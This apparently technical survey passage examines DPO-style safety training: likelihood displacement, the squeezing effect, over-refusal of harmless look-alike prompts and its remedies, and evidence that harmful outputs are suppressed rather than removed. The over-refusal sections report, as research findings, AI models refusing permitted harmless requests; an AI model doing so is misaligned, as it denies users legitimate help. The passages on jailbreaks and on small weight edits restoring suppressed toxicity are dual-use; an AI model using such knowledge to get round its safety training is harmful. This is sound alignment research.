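This happened because both responses in the pair were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. Both refusals lost probability, and some of it went to answers that complied. The "No" and "Never" experiment showed the same effect on a smaller scale than whole sentences. Choosing between the two refusals at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results.

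The result may not apply to pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, which is what most people mean by safety pairs. Razin and colleagues trained the same models on such pairs, using human-labelled SORRY-Bench responses from various other models. The preferred refusals gained probability, and the refusal rate did not drop. The comparison is slightly unfair, because these runs used a learning rate one-fifth of that in the failed runs. For each dataset, the researchers had picked the highest rate at which training was stable, which may also have enlarged the original drop.

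Other results in the study support the same explanation, though. In the Llama data, pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal mostly had lower length-normalised CHES scores than pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on either of the latter types alone reproduced the drop. The evidence is fairly good that similar pairs caused the failure, and it gives little reason to expect the same failure from pairs that clearly contrast a refusal with a harmful answer.

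A developer can still easily run into the problem, because each round of safety training increases the share of pairs in which both responses are refusals. Duan and colleagues found pairs in public datasets whose two responses are almost equally harmful, which poses a related risk.

### The squeezing effect

Shared representations explain why a preferred response can lose probability, and Ren and Sutherland's *squeezing effect* describes which response gains it. When training lowers the probability of a response that is already unlikely, probability moves from nearly all the other responses to the model's most likely one.

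Plain gradient ascent is enough to produce this effect. After five steps against harmful A on the toy prompt, harmful B was the most probable output. The table continues the example for five more steps of the same size.

| Response | Start | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 0.60 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |
| Harmful B | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Safe partial help | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
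| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

In the second five steps, harmful A had less than 0.01 of probability left to lose, but harmful B gained 0.27. Nearly all of that came from the two safe responses, which no term in the loss had targeted. The logit of the most probable alternative rises fastest, and as its lead grows, the logit increases become more unequal with each step. If the most probable alternative were a refusal, the same process would strengthen the refusal.

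Ren attributes the effect to "improperly applied gradient ascent". Mouiche and Bahi reproduced it in logistic regression with 50 and 1,000 classes, which uses neither preference pairs nor a deep network. NPO delays the effect because its push weakens during training.

On the toy prompt, DPO's two pushes cancel on the other logits, so it causes no squeezing. In longer responses, they stop cancelling once the safe and harmful responses diverge, because the model then predicts each harmful token after words that the safe response does not contain, and no upward push acts at that position. The update there is gradient ascent multiplied by DPO's weight. At β = 0.1, this weight starts at 0.5 and is still 0.19 when the gap reaches 14.5 nats. In Mouiche and Bahi's run on Pythia-410M, the model's most likely outputs gained 5.9 nats while unrelated responses lost 27.6.

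*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already ranks far below the preferred ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but DPO may not reduce the pair's weight enough to make the gradient from the dispreferred response negligible.

Ren and Sutherland suspected that squeezing also causes likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues disagree because the squeezing analysis holds the hidden embedding fixed, and their proof shows that the probability of a single pair's preferred response cannot fall under that condition. Their refusal experiment seems to support them: Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about three-quarters of the prompts before training and fewer afterwards, whereas squeezing alone would suggest more refusals. The two effects can occur in the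 same run, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from a fall in the preferred response's probability.

### Remedies

Filtering changes only the data. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of their SORRY-Bench pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more. However, 5% is only about 18 pairs, fewer than one batch of 32, so a single pass updates the weights once, compared with about 12 times for the full set. Less training probably helps explain why the refusal rate didn't fall, but not why it rose. A developer who already has a judge's labels could use a simpler rule and drop every pair whose two responses are of the same kind.

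A second remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term for the preferred response to the loss.

L = L_DPO − λ · log π(y_s | x)

The new term adds λ‖∇_s‖² to the rate at which the preferred response's log-probability changes. This is never negative, so a large enough λ outweighs the downward effect of the dispreferred response. On the SORRY-Bench pairs, the term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate further, even though the researchers had tuned λ for the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The term doesn't change how strongly training pushes down the dispreferred response, so it counteracts squeezing only by raising the probability of one alternative. Zhao and colleagues' DOOR loss extends this idea with a separate term for refusals.

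When the model being trained writes both responses in a pair (on-policy sampling), the rejected response is seldom unlikely enough to cause squeezing. But two samples from one model tend to resemble each other. The pairs that lowered the refusal rate and the filtered pairs that raised it were all on-policy, so on-policy sampling seems safe for this purpose only when the developer also checks that the two responses differ in whether they comply.

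Mouiche and Bahi instead change the gradient on dispreferred responses that are already unlikely. Their loss multiplies R_h by a gate g between 0 and 1.

L = −log σ( β(R_s − g·R_h) ), with g = σ( a(s − τ) )

The number s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the dispreferred response, τ is a threshold, and a sets how sharply the gate closes. With their settings of τ = 0.10 and a = 50, the gate is almost fully open at s = 0.3 and half open at s = 0.10, and it lets through about 2% of the push at s = 0.02. A second version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities. At its default settings, this gate always lets through at least 44% of the push. Training treats g as a constant, so it cannot lower the loss by changing the gate.

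The gate also lets training keep raising the preferred response's probability. Suppose the dispreferred response's log-probability has fallen by 50 nats and the preferred one's has not changed. At β = 0.1, DPO's weight on the pair has shrunk to 0.007, and training has almost stopped for both responses. With g = 0.1, the gap used in the loss is only 5 nats, and the weight is 0.38.

The table compares changes in log-probability, in nats, on Pythia-410M after training on 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs. Extended fine-tuning, a remedy from Ren and Sutherland, adds supervised training before DPO. DPO-Shift scales down the dispreferred term by the same factor for every pair, and Cal-DPO adds penalties that pull R_s towards 1/(2β) and R_h towards −1/(2β).

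| Method | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | −12.2 | −23.3 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO, whole response | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | +1.3 | −7.6 | −3.9 |

The methods that limit how far the gap can grow, or how hard a rare response is pushed, did much better than the others. Gating performed only slightly better than Cal-DPO, a simpler change. Under gated DPO, preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models, of up to 7 billion parameters, and two datasets. However, the need for gating varied a lot. Under ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF, preferred responses lost 6.2 nats in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, an older model of the same size.

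Better probabilities may not mean better answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, used as judges, chose the gated models' answers over those of the ungated versions in 52% to 69% of cases, but the comparison used only 30 prompts, too few to distinguish 52% from chance. Mouiche and Bahi did not test refusals or harmful requests.

When the dispreferred responses are harmful, the smaller drops in the third column of the table are also a drawback. Gating reduced the average drop in the log-probability of dispreferred responses from 26.4 nats to 7.3, which still makes them about 1,500 times less likely than before. In LLaMA-7B, the percentile version left them very slightly more likely than at the start. A developer might accept that for a clumsy summary but probably not for weapon instructions. They could reasonably set a lower threshold for the most dangerous examples, though this would cause more squeezing.

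## Refusal of harmless requests

Likelihood displacement and squeezing move probability between responses to the same prompt. Training also changes responses to other prompts, so safety training that makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests also makes it more likely to refuse some harmless ones. The risk is highest for harmless requests worded like harmful ones.

### How refusals spread

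Suppose a model chooses between refusing and answering a prompt based only on whether the prompt contains a dangerous word, such as "kill", and whether the user intends harm. The refusal's lead is its logit minus the answer's.

lead = −3 + a · (dangerous word) + b · (harmful intent)

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The weights a and b start at zero, so the model refuses every prompt with probability 0.05. Training on a DPO pair that prefers a refusal on a harmful prompt raises the lead. The harmful prompt has both features, so each step raises a and b equally. The table shows the result when both reach 3.

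| Prompt | Dangerous word | Harmful intent | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Yes | Yes | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Harmless look-alike | Yes | No | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary | No | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A model with a = 6 and b = 0 would fit the training data equally well, but it would refuse harmless look-alikes as often as harmful prompts. If every safety pair prefers a refusal, the data has nothing to indicate where refusals should stop.

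Real models show the same pattern. For *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, researchers at Huawei fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. During training, the models refused more harmful prompts, but also more harmless prompts that resembled them. The two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, eventually responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rates for the harmless look-alikes passed 20%. For part of its training, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had about a 10% chance of refusing even an ordinary question about how hurricanes form.

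The researchers attribute this to K, the factor in Ren and Sutherland's formula that measures how much training on one prompt carries over to another. K between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes was high from the start and stayed roughly constant, so fine-tuning taught the model to refuse without teaching it to tell the two apart.

A model that refuses harmless requests may still contain some of the information it needs to tell them from harmful ones. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden representations in Llama-2-7B-Chat to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier for layer 13 ranked the harmful one as more harmful 86% of the time. By layer 29 of 32, this had fallen to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

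Training on harmful prompts can also change how a model responds to a look-alike, a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one. Let m be the log-probability of a refusal on the look-alike minus that of a helpful answer. A small step of size η on the harmful prompts changes m by approximately η∇m · d, where d is the update direction and ∇m is the gradient of m with respect to the model's parameters.

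Δm ≈ η ⟨g_refuse − g_help, g_harm⟩

g_harm is the average gradient of the loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals. g_refuse and g_help are the gradients of the loss on the look-alike, with a refusal and a helpful answer as their respective targets. The refusal becomes more likely relative to the helpful answer whenever g_harm aligns better with g_refuse than with g_help. A condition that guarantees this held for 70% to 84% of look-alikes, depending on the model and the stage of training. However, the predicted changes in m correlated only modestly (0.24 to 0.37) with the changes after an actual step, so the formula probably captures only part of the cause.

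Chen and colleagues found that the gradients from harmful prompts are unusually concentrated in a few directions, which lets their effects add up. This could be because refusals all sound alike. To test that explanation, they paired ordinary prompts with the same 200 refusals and measured how much of the gradients' total squared length lay in the ten strongest directions. They repeated the measurement after subtracting each group's average gradient.

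| Prompts and responses | Share in ten directions | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, refusals | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary prompts, the same refusals | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary prompts, helpful answers | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Changing only the responses raised the share from 0.29 to 0.57, more than half the difference between the top and bottom rows. Repetitive refusals therefore explain much of the concentration, but not all. Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to an interaction between harmful prompts and refusals. Similarity among the harmful prompts could also explain it. A fourth group, of harmful prompts with compliant answers, would help separate these explanations.

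Both studies used supervised fine-tuning. DPO also raises the probability of the refusal, so the same mechanism should apply, but neither study tested this.

### Refusals and nonsense

Training that lowers the probability of a harmful answer beginning "Here are the steps" will probably also lower the probability of similar answers to harmless requests that resemble the harmful one. DPO also trains the model towards a replacement, usually a refusal, so its errors on harmless requests tend to be refusals. The models that answered "I don't know" to commonsense questions after training on TOFU made the same kind of error, with "I don't know" as the replacement.

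Inverted-gradient training discourages harmful answers without teaching the model what to say instead, so its errors on harmless requests tend to be evasive or incoherent answers rather than refusals. Yao and colleagues' models mostly answered harmful questions with blanks or nonsense, while a retain loss protected ordinary answers. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fall between the harmful and ordinary training data, and the training doesn't specify how to treat them. The difference from direct preference optimisation is only a tendency, because the probability removed from harmful answers mostly goes to the most likely alternative. In a chat model that already refuses often, this may be a refusal, so inverted-gradient training could cause over-refusal as well.

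A refusal is usually the less damaging error, because the user can tell what happened and rephrase the question.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the most widely used small test for refusal of harmless requests. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types, which include words with a harmless second meaning, figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions, historical events and private details of fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by slightly editing the safe ones, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone.

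The researchers read every response and labelled it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal might contain a warning that killing time at an airport is unsafe, followed by suggestions for doing it. The table gives their results for safe prompts. These results are now out of date. A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the conversation.

| Model, 2023 | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
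|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Llama 2 treated a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for illegal substances. Röttger and colleagues call this excessive sensitivity to particular words "lexical overfitting", and it corresponds to a large a in the example above. The system prompt contributed as well as training, since removing it cut Llama 2's full refusals by more than half. Mistral without a system prompt refused almost no safe prompts, but it also complied with more unsafe prompts than any other setup tested.

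Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama-3-70B could already answer nearly all the safe prompts. They automated the writing of harder ones. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to be refused. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The resulting benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, plus about 600 harmful ones to catch models that answer everything. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused.

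Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing the hard safe prompts was 0.89. Models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more safe ones too, although this does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable. Newer models generally refused fewer safe prompts than their predecessors.

Some of OR-Bench's "safe" prompts are probably harmful. In a check against expert labels, the voting models accepted 16% of the harmful prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate from this that up to 1.8% of the accepted prompts are harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000. Such prompts are probably more common in the hard subset, because models have good reason to refuse them. A model may therefore be right to refuse some prompts in that subset.

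Both tests also measure little of an answer's quality. XSTest counts any direct attempt as compliance, however inaccurate, and OR-Bench's full set detects refusals by matching keywords. Chen and colleagues asked three people to rate how a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained to over-refuse less responded to 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Of the responses, 10% counted as refusals, 76% were both helpful and correct, and the remaining 14% would have passed a refusal test without being much use.

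### The cost of a small rise

Harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, so a small rise in over-refusal can affect many people. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and safety training reduces the number of these that the model answers from 200 to 50. If the same training raises the refusal rate on the other 999,000 requests by half a percentage point, the model refuses about 5,000 more harmless requests, or about 33 for each harmful answer prevented.

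Whether the unnecessary refusals are worthwhile depends on the harm they prevent. Preventing 150 sets of usable weapon instructions would easily justify 5,000 of them, but 150 rude jokes would not. The calculation also treats every harmful answer as equally useful to the person asking, although some people could find the same information elsewhere.

XSTest cannot measure a change smaller than 0.4 percentage points, because it has only 250 prompts. OR-Bench has enough prompts to measure smaller changes, but both tests consist entirely of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the share of such prompts in real traffic is unknown. If they make up 1% of harmless requests and no others are affected, a 10-point rise in refusals on a perfectly representative test would mean only about 1,000 more refusals per million harmless requests. A developer needs a sample of ordinary requests as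 well as a benchmark to estimate the increase in refusals in real use.

### Reversed pairs and retain data

The most direct remedy is to add preference pairs that favour answering. The developer collects harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, for instance by rewriting harmful prompts, as Cui and colleagues did, and checks that the rewritten prompts are safe. For each prompt, the developer pairs a helpful answer with a refusal and marks the answer as preferred.

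In the two-feature example, a reversed pair lowers a and doesn't change b, because a look-alike prompt has the dangerous word but no harmful intent. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, their effects on a cancel at the start of DPO training and only b rises. Later, a falls below zero, and the model refuses harmful prompts because of their intent alone. A real model can learn this only to the extent that its representations distinguish harmful prompts from look-alikes.

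Ordinary retain data would not help in this example because it has neither feature, so it leaves both weights unchanged. This fits the results in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, where 20,000 ordinary examples did not prevent over-refusal on look-alikes. A KL retain loss on look-alikes could protect them without written answers, if the original model answered them well.

Both 2026 studies tested supervised training on look-alikes with helpful answers, but neither tested reversed pairs. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts and 100 look-alikes with answers. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised the share of answered prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset from 26% to 66%, while safety on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts, stayed at 96%. In the Huawei study, adding look-alikes from XSTest to the training data helped much less, possibly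 because they made up a smaller share of the data. Look-alikes were 20% of Chen and colleagues' data, whereas XSTest's 250 safe prompts would be only about 1% of the Huawei data.

Another way to reduce over-refusal is to give harmful prompts less weight in training, but this can also make the model less safe. When Chen and colleagues halved that weight on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of hard OR-Bench prompts answered rose only from 66% to 69%, while safety on JailbreakBench fell from 96% to 86%.

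### Separating harmful prompts from look-alikes

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a stage before safety training, called contrastive refinement, that teaches the model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless prompts that resemble them. This stage uses 500 harmful prompts and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest, without responses. A contrastive loss makes the prompts' representations at a middle layer more similar within each group and less similar between groups, giving the most weight to pairs that are still difficult to separate. The later layers stay frozen, and ordinary safety fine-tuning follows.

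Under several simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that the similarity of two prompts' representations sets an upper limit on K. Their measurements show that K fell substantially between harmful prompts and look-alikes, although lowering the limit does not guarantee this. The table gives the share of look-alikes answered and the share of safe responses to harmful prompts.

| Model and training | XSTest answered | OR-Bench answered | Safe responses |
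|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety fine-tuning | 73% | 72% | 72% |
| – with look-alikes added | 75% | 69% | 77% |
| – after contrastive refinement | 98% | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety fine-tuning | 66% | 34% | 95% |
| – with look-alikes added | 74% | 53% | 95% |
| – after contrastive refinement | 93% | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, safety fine-tuning | 79% | 59% | 93% |
| – with look-alikes added | 84% | 59% | 91% |
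| – after contrastive refinement | 93% | 85% | 91% |

The XSTest column overstates the method's benefit because the same prompts appeared in training. The OR-Bench gains are better evidence, and they are large on all three models. Answer quality fell somewhat, however. For each of the two larger models, a GPT-4o mini judge preferred the refined version's answers to the plain fine-tuned version's in only 46% of comparisons.

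Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, finds the ten main directions of the gradients from harmful prompts paired with refusals. When the model trains on a helpful answer to a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, GOAL removes the part of the gradient that lies along those directions. It leaves the gradients from harmful and ordinary prompts unchanged and adds a contrastive loss at the last layer.

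For most of the harmless look-alike prompts measured, a training step towards the helpful answer along the harmful directions would have raised the refusal's log-probability more than the answer's. Removing those directions from the helpful gradient can therefore reduce refusals, but the choice of directions matters. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, plain fine-tuning led the model to answer 66% of hard OR-Bench prompts. Removing the harmful directions, without the contrastive loss, raised that share to 72%, while removing ten random directions instead lowered it to 60%.

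Contrastive refinement was also retested on chat models. Each cell below gives the share of hard OR-Bench prompts the model answered, then the share of its JailbreakBench responses that were safe.

| Training | Gemma-7B-it | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62%, 90% | 26%, 96% | 84%, 97% |
| Fine-tuning with answered look-alikes | 58%, 96% | 66%, 96% | 86%, 98% |
| Contrastive refinement | 63%, 89% | 73%, 94% | 85%, 95% |
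| GOAL | 70%, 97% | 77%, 96% | 86%, 98% |

Contrastive refinement did less well here, and all three models were less safe after it than after plain fine-tuning. The comparison may put it at a disadvantage, because its designers meant it for base models without safety training. GOAL did best on the two older models, but on Llama-2-7B-Chat plain fine-tuning with answered look-alikes achieved about four-fifths of GOAL's improvement. On Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, the two were practically equal. A developer with a recent model would probably do well to try plain fine-tuning before either of the more elaborate methods.

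### Training for the safest useful answer

With all these remedies, the model still either refuses or answers, and many requests fit neither option well. Someone who asks how car thieves work might be a worried owner or a thief, and a general overview would help the owner without giving the thief much. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, which is based on the safety of the model's output rather than the user's apparent intent. OpenAI used it in GPT-5.

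Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to choose among a direct answer, a safe completion that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1.

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a detailed dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and its reward is 0. A flat refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.1, while a general answer that scores 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6. The low reward for a flat refusal encourages the model to give safe responses that are still useful. Helpfulness includes good alternatives and clear explanations of a refusal, so a model can earn some reward even when it must not answer the question.

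Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise matched models, built with a setup like that of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and sampled four responses to each. Automatic graders rated the safe-completion model safer on prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Among safe responses, its helpfulness scores were slightly higher on benign and unclear prompts and more than a point higher on malicious ones, on a 1-to-4 scale.

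The large gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2. The small gain on benign prompts is more relevant to over-refusal. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless, the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful and equally safe.

Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy compared the same two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. The evidence is fairly good that the change of target made the model more useful without making it less safe, although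 OpenAI was testing its own method.

Yuan and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. On the biological prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The models differ in many other ways, so the training method may account for only some of this gap.

A developer could apply the same idea in DPO by ranking safe partial help above both the harmful answer and a flat refusal. But a partial answer shares more content with the harmful one than a refusal does, which raises the risk of likelihood displacement. The developer would need to check that training makes the partial answer more likely and that the answer leaves out the dangerous details.

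## Whether a harmful output is removed or only made unlikely

Attack success rates and over-refusal tests measure a model's behaviour on a set of test prompts. A model can do well on both and still produce harmful answers under other conditions. A developer who trains against harmful responses may have any of three aims, and success at one is often weak evidence of success at the others.

| Aim | Meaning | Sign of failure |
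|---|---|---|
| Rarity | The model seldom gives the harmful response to prompts like those in its training | Ordinary harmful requests still work |
| Robustness | The model also withholds it in unfamiliar contexts | A jailbreak or an odd format obtains it |
| Removal | The weights no longer hold the knowledge behind it | Training on other material brings it back |

Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO all compute their losses from the log-probabilities of particular responses to particular prompts. Gradient ascent and NPO train the model to make harmful responses less likely on those prompts. DPO does so less directly, by widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the safe and harmful responses. None of these losses has a term for what the weights contain or for unfamiliar prompts, so robustness to unfamiliar prompts depends on how the effect of training generalises.

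A small change to the toy prompt shows why a harmful output can become unlikely without being removed. Suppose harmful A's logit is z = k − g·c, where k represents the model's knowledge of the instructions, g represents a learned habit of suppressing them, and c is 1 when the prompt resembles the training prompts and 0 when it does not. At the start, k is 2.48 and g is 0. Training then lowers z by 5, which cuts harmful A's probability from 0.60 to 0.01 if the other logits stay fixed.

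The gradients for k and g have the same size, so each supplies half of the change. In an unfamiliar context, only the fall in k has an effect, and it lowers harmful A's probability to 0.11. If a retain loss holds k in place because harmless answers need the same knowledge, the whole change has to come from g. Harmful A's probability in an unfamiliar context then stays at 0.60, its value before training.

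Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the DOOR loss, argue that refusal training does not directly remove harmful knowledge, so they add NPO to remove it. But NPO's loss is equally low whether k has fallen or g has risen.

Evaluators therefore need a separate test for removal. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) proposes one that uses facts that can't be guessed from one another. After unlearning, the evaluators retrain the model on some of the facts and ask about the rest. If the model answers correctly, it can't have learned the answers from the retraining data, so the unlearning had only hidden those facts.

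### Passwords that a model had only learned to avoid

Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, applied similar logic to text that appeared in a model's training only as a negative example. Developers often train against a model's worst failures, and these examples may contain sensitive information, such as a leaked password or an unpatched bug. A model may have to memorise something about a particular string to avoid producing it.

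The experiment used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and passwords of 16 tokens from an alphabet of 26. The model first learned to produce random passwords after the word "regular". DPO then trained it to prefer random passwords to 2,560 negative ones, each appearing 60 times, until it gave the negative ones extremely low probability. Finally, Roger fine-tuned the model to produce 95% of the negative passwords after a different word, "reverse", while continuing the DPO training. He never trained the model to produce the other 128.

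During this last stage, the 128 held-back passwords became more likely than chance after "reverse", by an average of 13% per token at the peak. The effect was consistent across eight runs (p < 0.0003). Random passwords stayed slightly below chance, so choosing the peak does not explain the result.

The effect is too small for anyone to extract a password this way. It raises the probability of a token from 0.038 to 0.043, which makes a typical held-back password about seven times as likely as a random guess, but its probability is still below one in 10²¹. Even so, the result shows that DPO can store information about a string while making that string very unlikely, and that other training can lead the model to use some of that information to make the string more likely.

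The effect needed special conditions. Roger froze the second half of the network during the first DPO stage, so the model had to store the passwords in earlier layers, where it could use them when given a different prompt. The effect disappeared without this freezing or without the two different prefixes. It also appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when the held-back passwords made up less than 25% of the negative ones.

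In the online discussion of Roger's post, *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively reinforced text*, one reader pointed out that the process that made the other negative passwords more likely seemed to make the held-back ones more likely too. The reader compared this with earlier work on out-of-context meta-learning, in which training a model to use some of the documents it had seen also made it use the others. Roger agreed that the technique was of the same kind.

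The paper sketches a circuit in which a single switch makes the model produce memorised text instead of avoiding it. When another reader asked about the mechanism, Roger said he would not bet on anything so precise, because the real generalisation was far from perfect. He suggested that it might be "leakage" between neighbouring directions in the model's representations. A general switch would probably work better in more capable models, but there is less reason to expect leakage to do so.

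Unlike these passwords, most harmful responses are similar to something the model could already produce before safety training. Roger makes the same point about jailbreaks, which mostly recover abilities from pre-training. The experiment is more relevant when negative examples contain dangerous details that the model did not know, for instance because an expert wrote them. A developer can avoid that risk by leaving out such details.

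### What DPO changes inside a model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked inside GPT-2 medium for the ability to write toxic text, before and after DPO. Each of the model's 24 layers has 4,096 feed-forward neurons, and each neuron adds a vector to its running representation of the text.

layer output = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the representation that reaches the neurons, kᵢ determines which inputs activate neuron i, and mᵢ is the strength of that activation. The vector vᵢ makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's representations, and picked the 128 vectors most similar to the direction the classifier had learned. Many of these vectors promote insults and swear words.

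They then trained the model with DPO on toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, stopping after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. The model's weights, including the toxic vectors vᵢ, had hardly changed. But small changes across many earlier neurons together shifted x away from the inputs that activate the toxic neurons, so mᵢ fell.

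Lee and colleagues made a small edit to a few of the weights, and the toxicity score returned to 0.46 with no rise in perplexity. So DPO had made toxic outputs unlikely without removing them. They suspect that DPO's changes were small and scattered because the KL constraint kept the model close to the reference. They did not test this, and a short training run might leave the weights nearly unchanged under any loss.

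Lee and colleagues' account of which neurons matter turned out to be incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), which Lee co-wrote, Yang, Sondej and colleagues copied the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons after DPO into the original model. If DPO worked mainly by reducing these neurons' activity, this should have reproduced most of the fall in toxicity, but it did not.

| Model | Share of DPO's effect reproduced |
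|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% |

Most of DPO's effect on toxicity came from slight shifts in all the feed-forward neurons. Just over half of the neurons moved the representation away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, but the net effect was a reduction. The neurons that reduced toxicity included some that counteract toxic text and had become more active. Copying only the shifts that reduced toxicity lowered it more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, but slightly less in Llama and Gemma.

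The vectors again barely changed, so the later study supports Lee and colleagues' view that DPO leaves the underlying mechanism in place. It also suggests that deleting a few toxic neurons is unlikely to remove the harmful output. Both studies concern offensive language, though, and DPO might act differently on dangerous instructions, which depend more on knowledge than on tone.

### Three ways of training refusals

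In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse harmful requests by supervised fine-tuning, by supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and by ORPO. Each cell below gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial harmful prompts, followed by the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
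|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56%, 6% | 59%, 0.4% | 51%, 17% |
| Supervised | 48%, 60% | 44%, 36% | 35%, 62% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 45%, 43% | 39%, 1% | 37%, 24% |
| ORPO | 22%, 34% | 3%, 32% | 19%, 32% |

These jailbreaks differ from the training prompts, so the attack success rates test robustness. ORPO did best on all three models and refused fewer harmless prompts than plain supervised training. On a second set, StrongREJECT, training with reasoning came much closer to ORPO (6.7% against 1.2% for Llama, and 4.3% against 3.8% for Qwen).

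The comparison is somewhat uneven. The supervised methods used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts for training. ORPO, which needs preference pairs, used 11,179 prompts matched to a safety dataset. The additional safety examples could explain part of ORPO's lead. ORPO's loss also differs from DPO's, so the results may not carry over to DPO.

Nguyen and colleagues then measured how much each part of a model contributes to a refusal. The pattern depended at least as much on the model as on the loss. In the supervised version of Llama, one attention head, a component that carries information between positions in the text, worked strongly against refusal. Its effect was less than half as large under ORPO, where many feed-forward blocks contributed to refusal. In Gemma, the contributions were already spread evenly after supervised training, and in Qwen the feed-forward blocks contributed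 most under every method.

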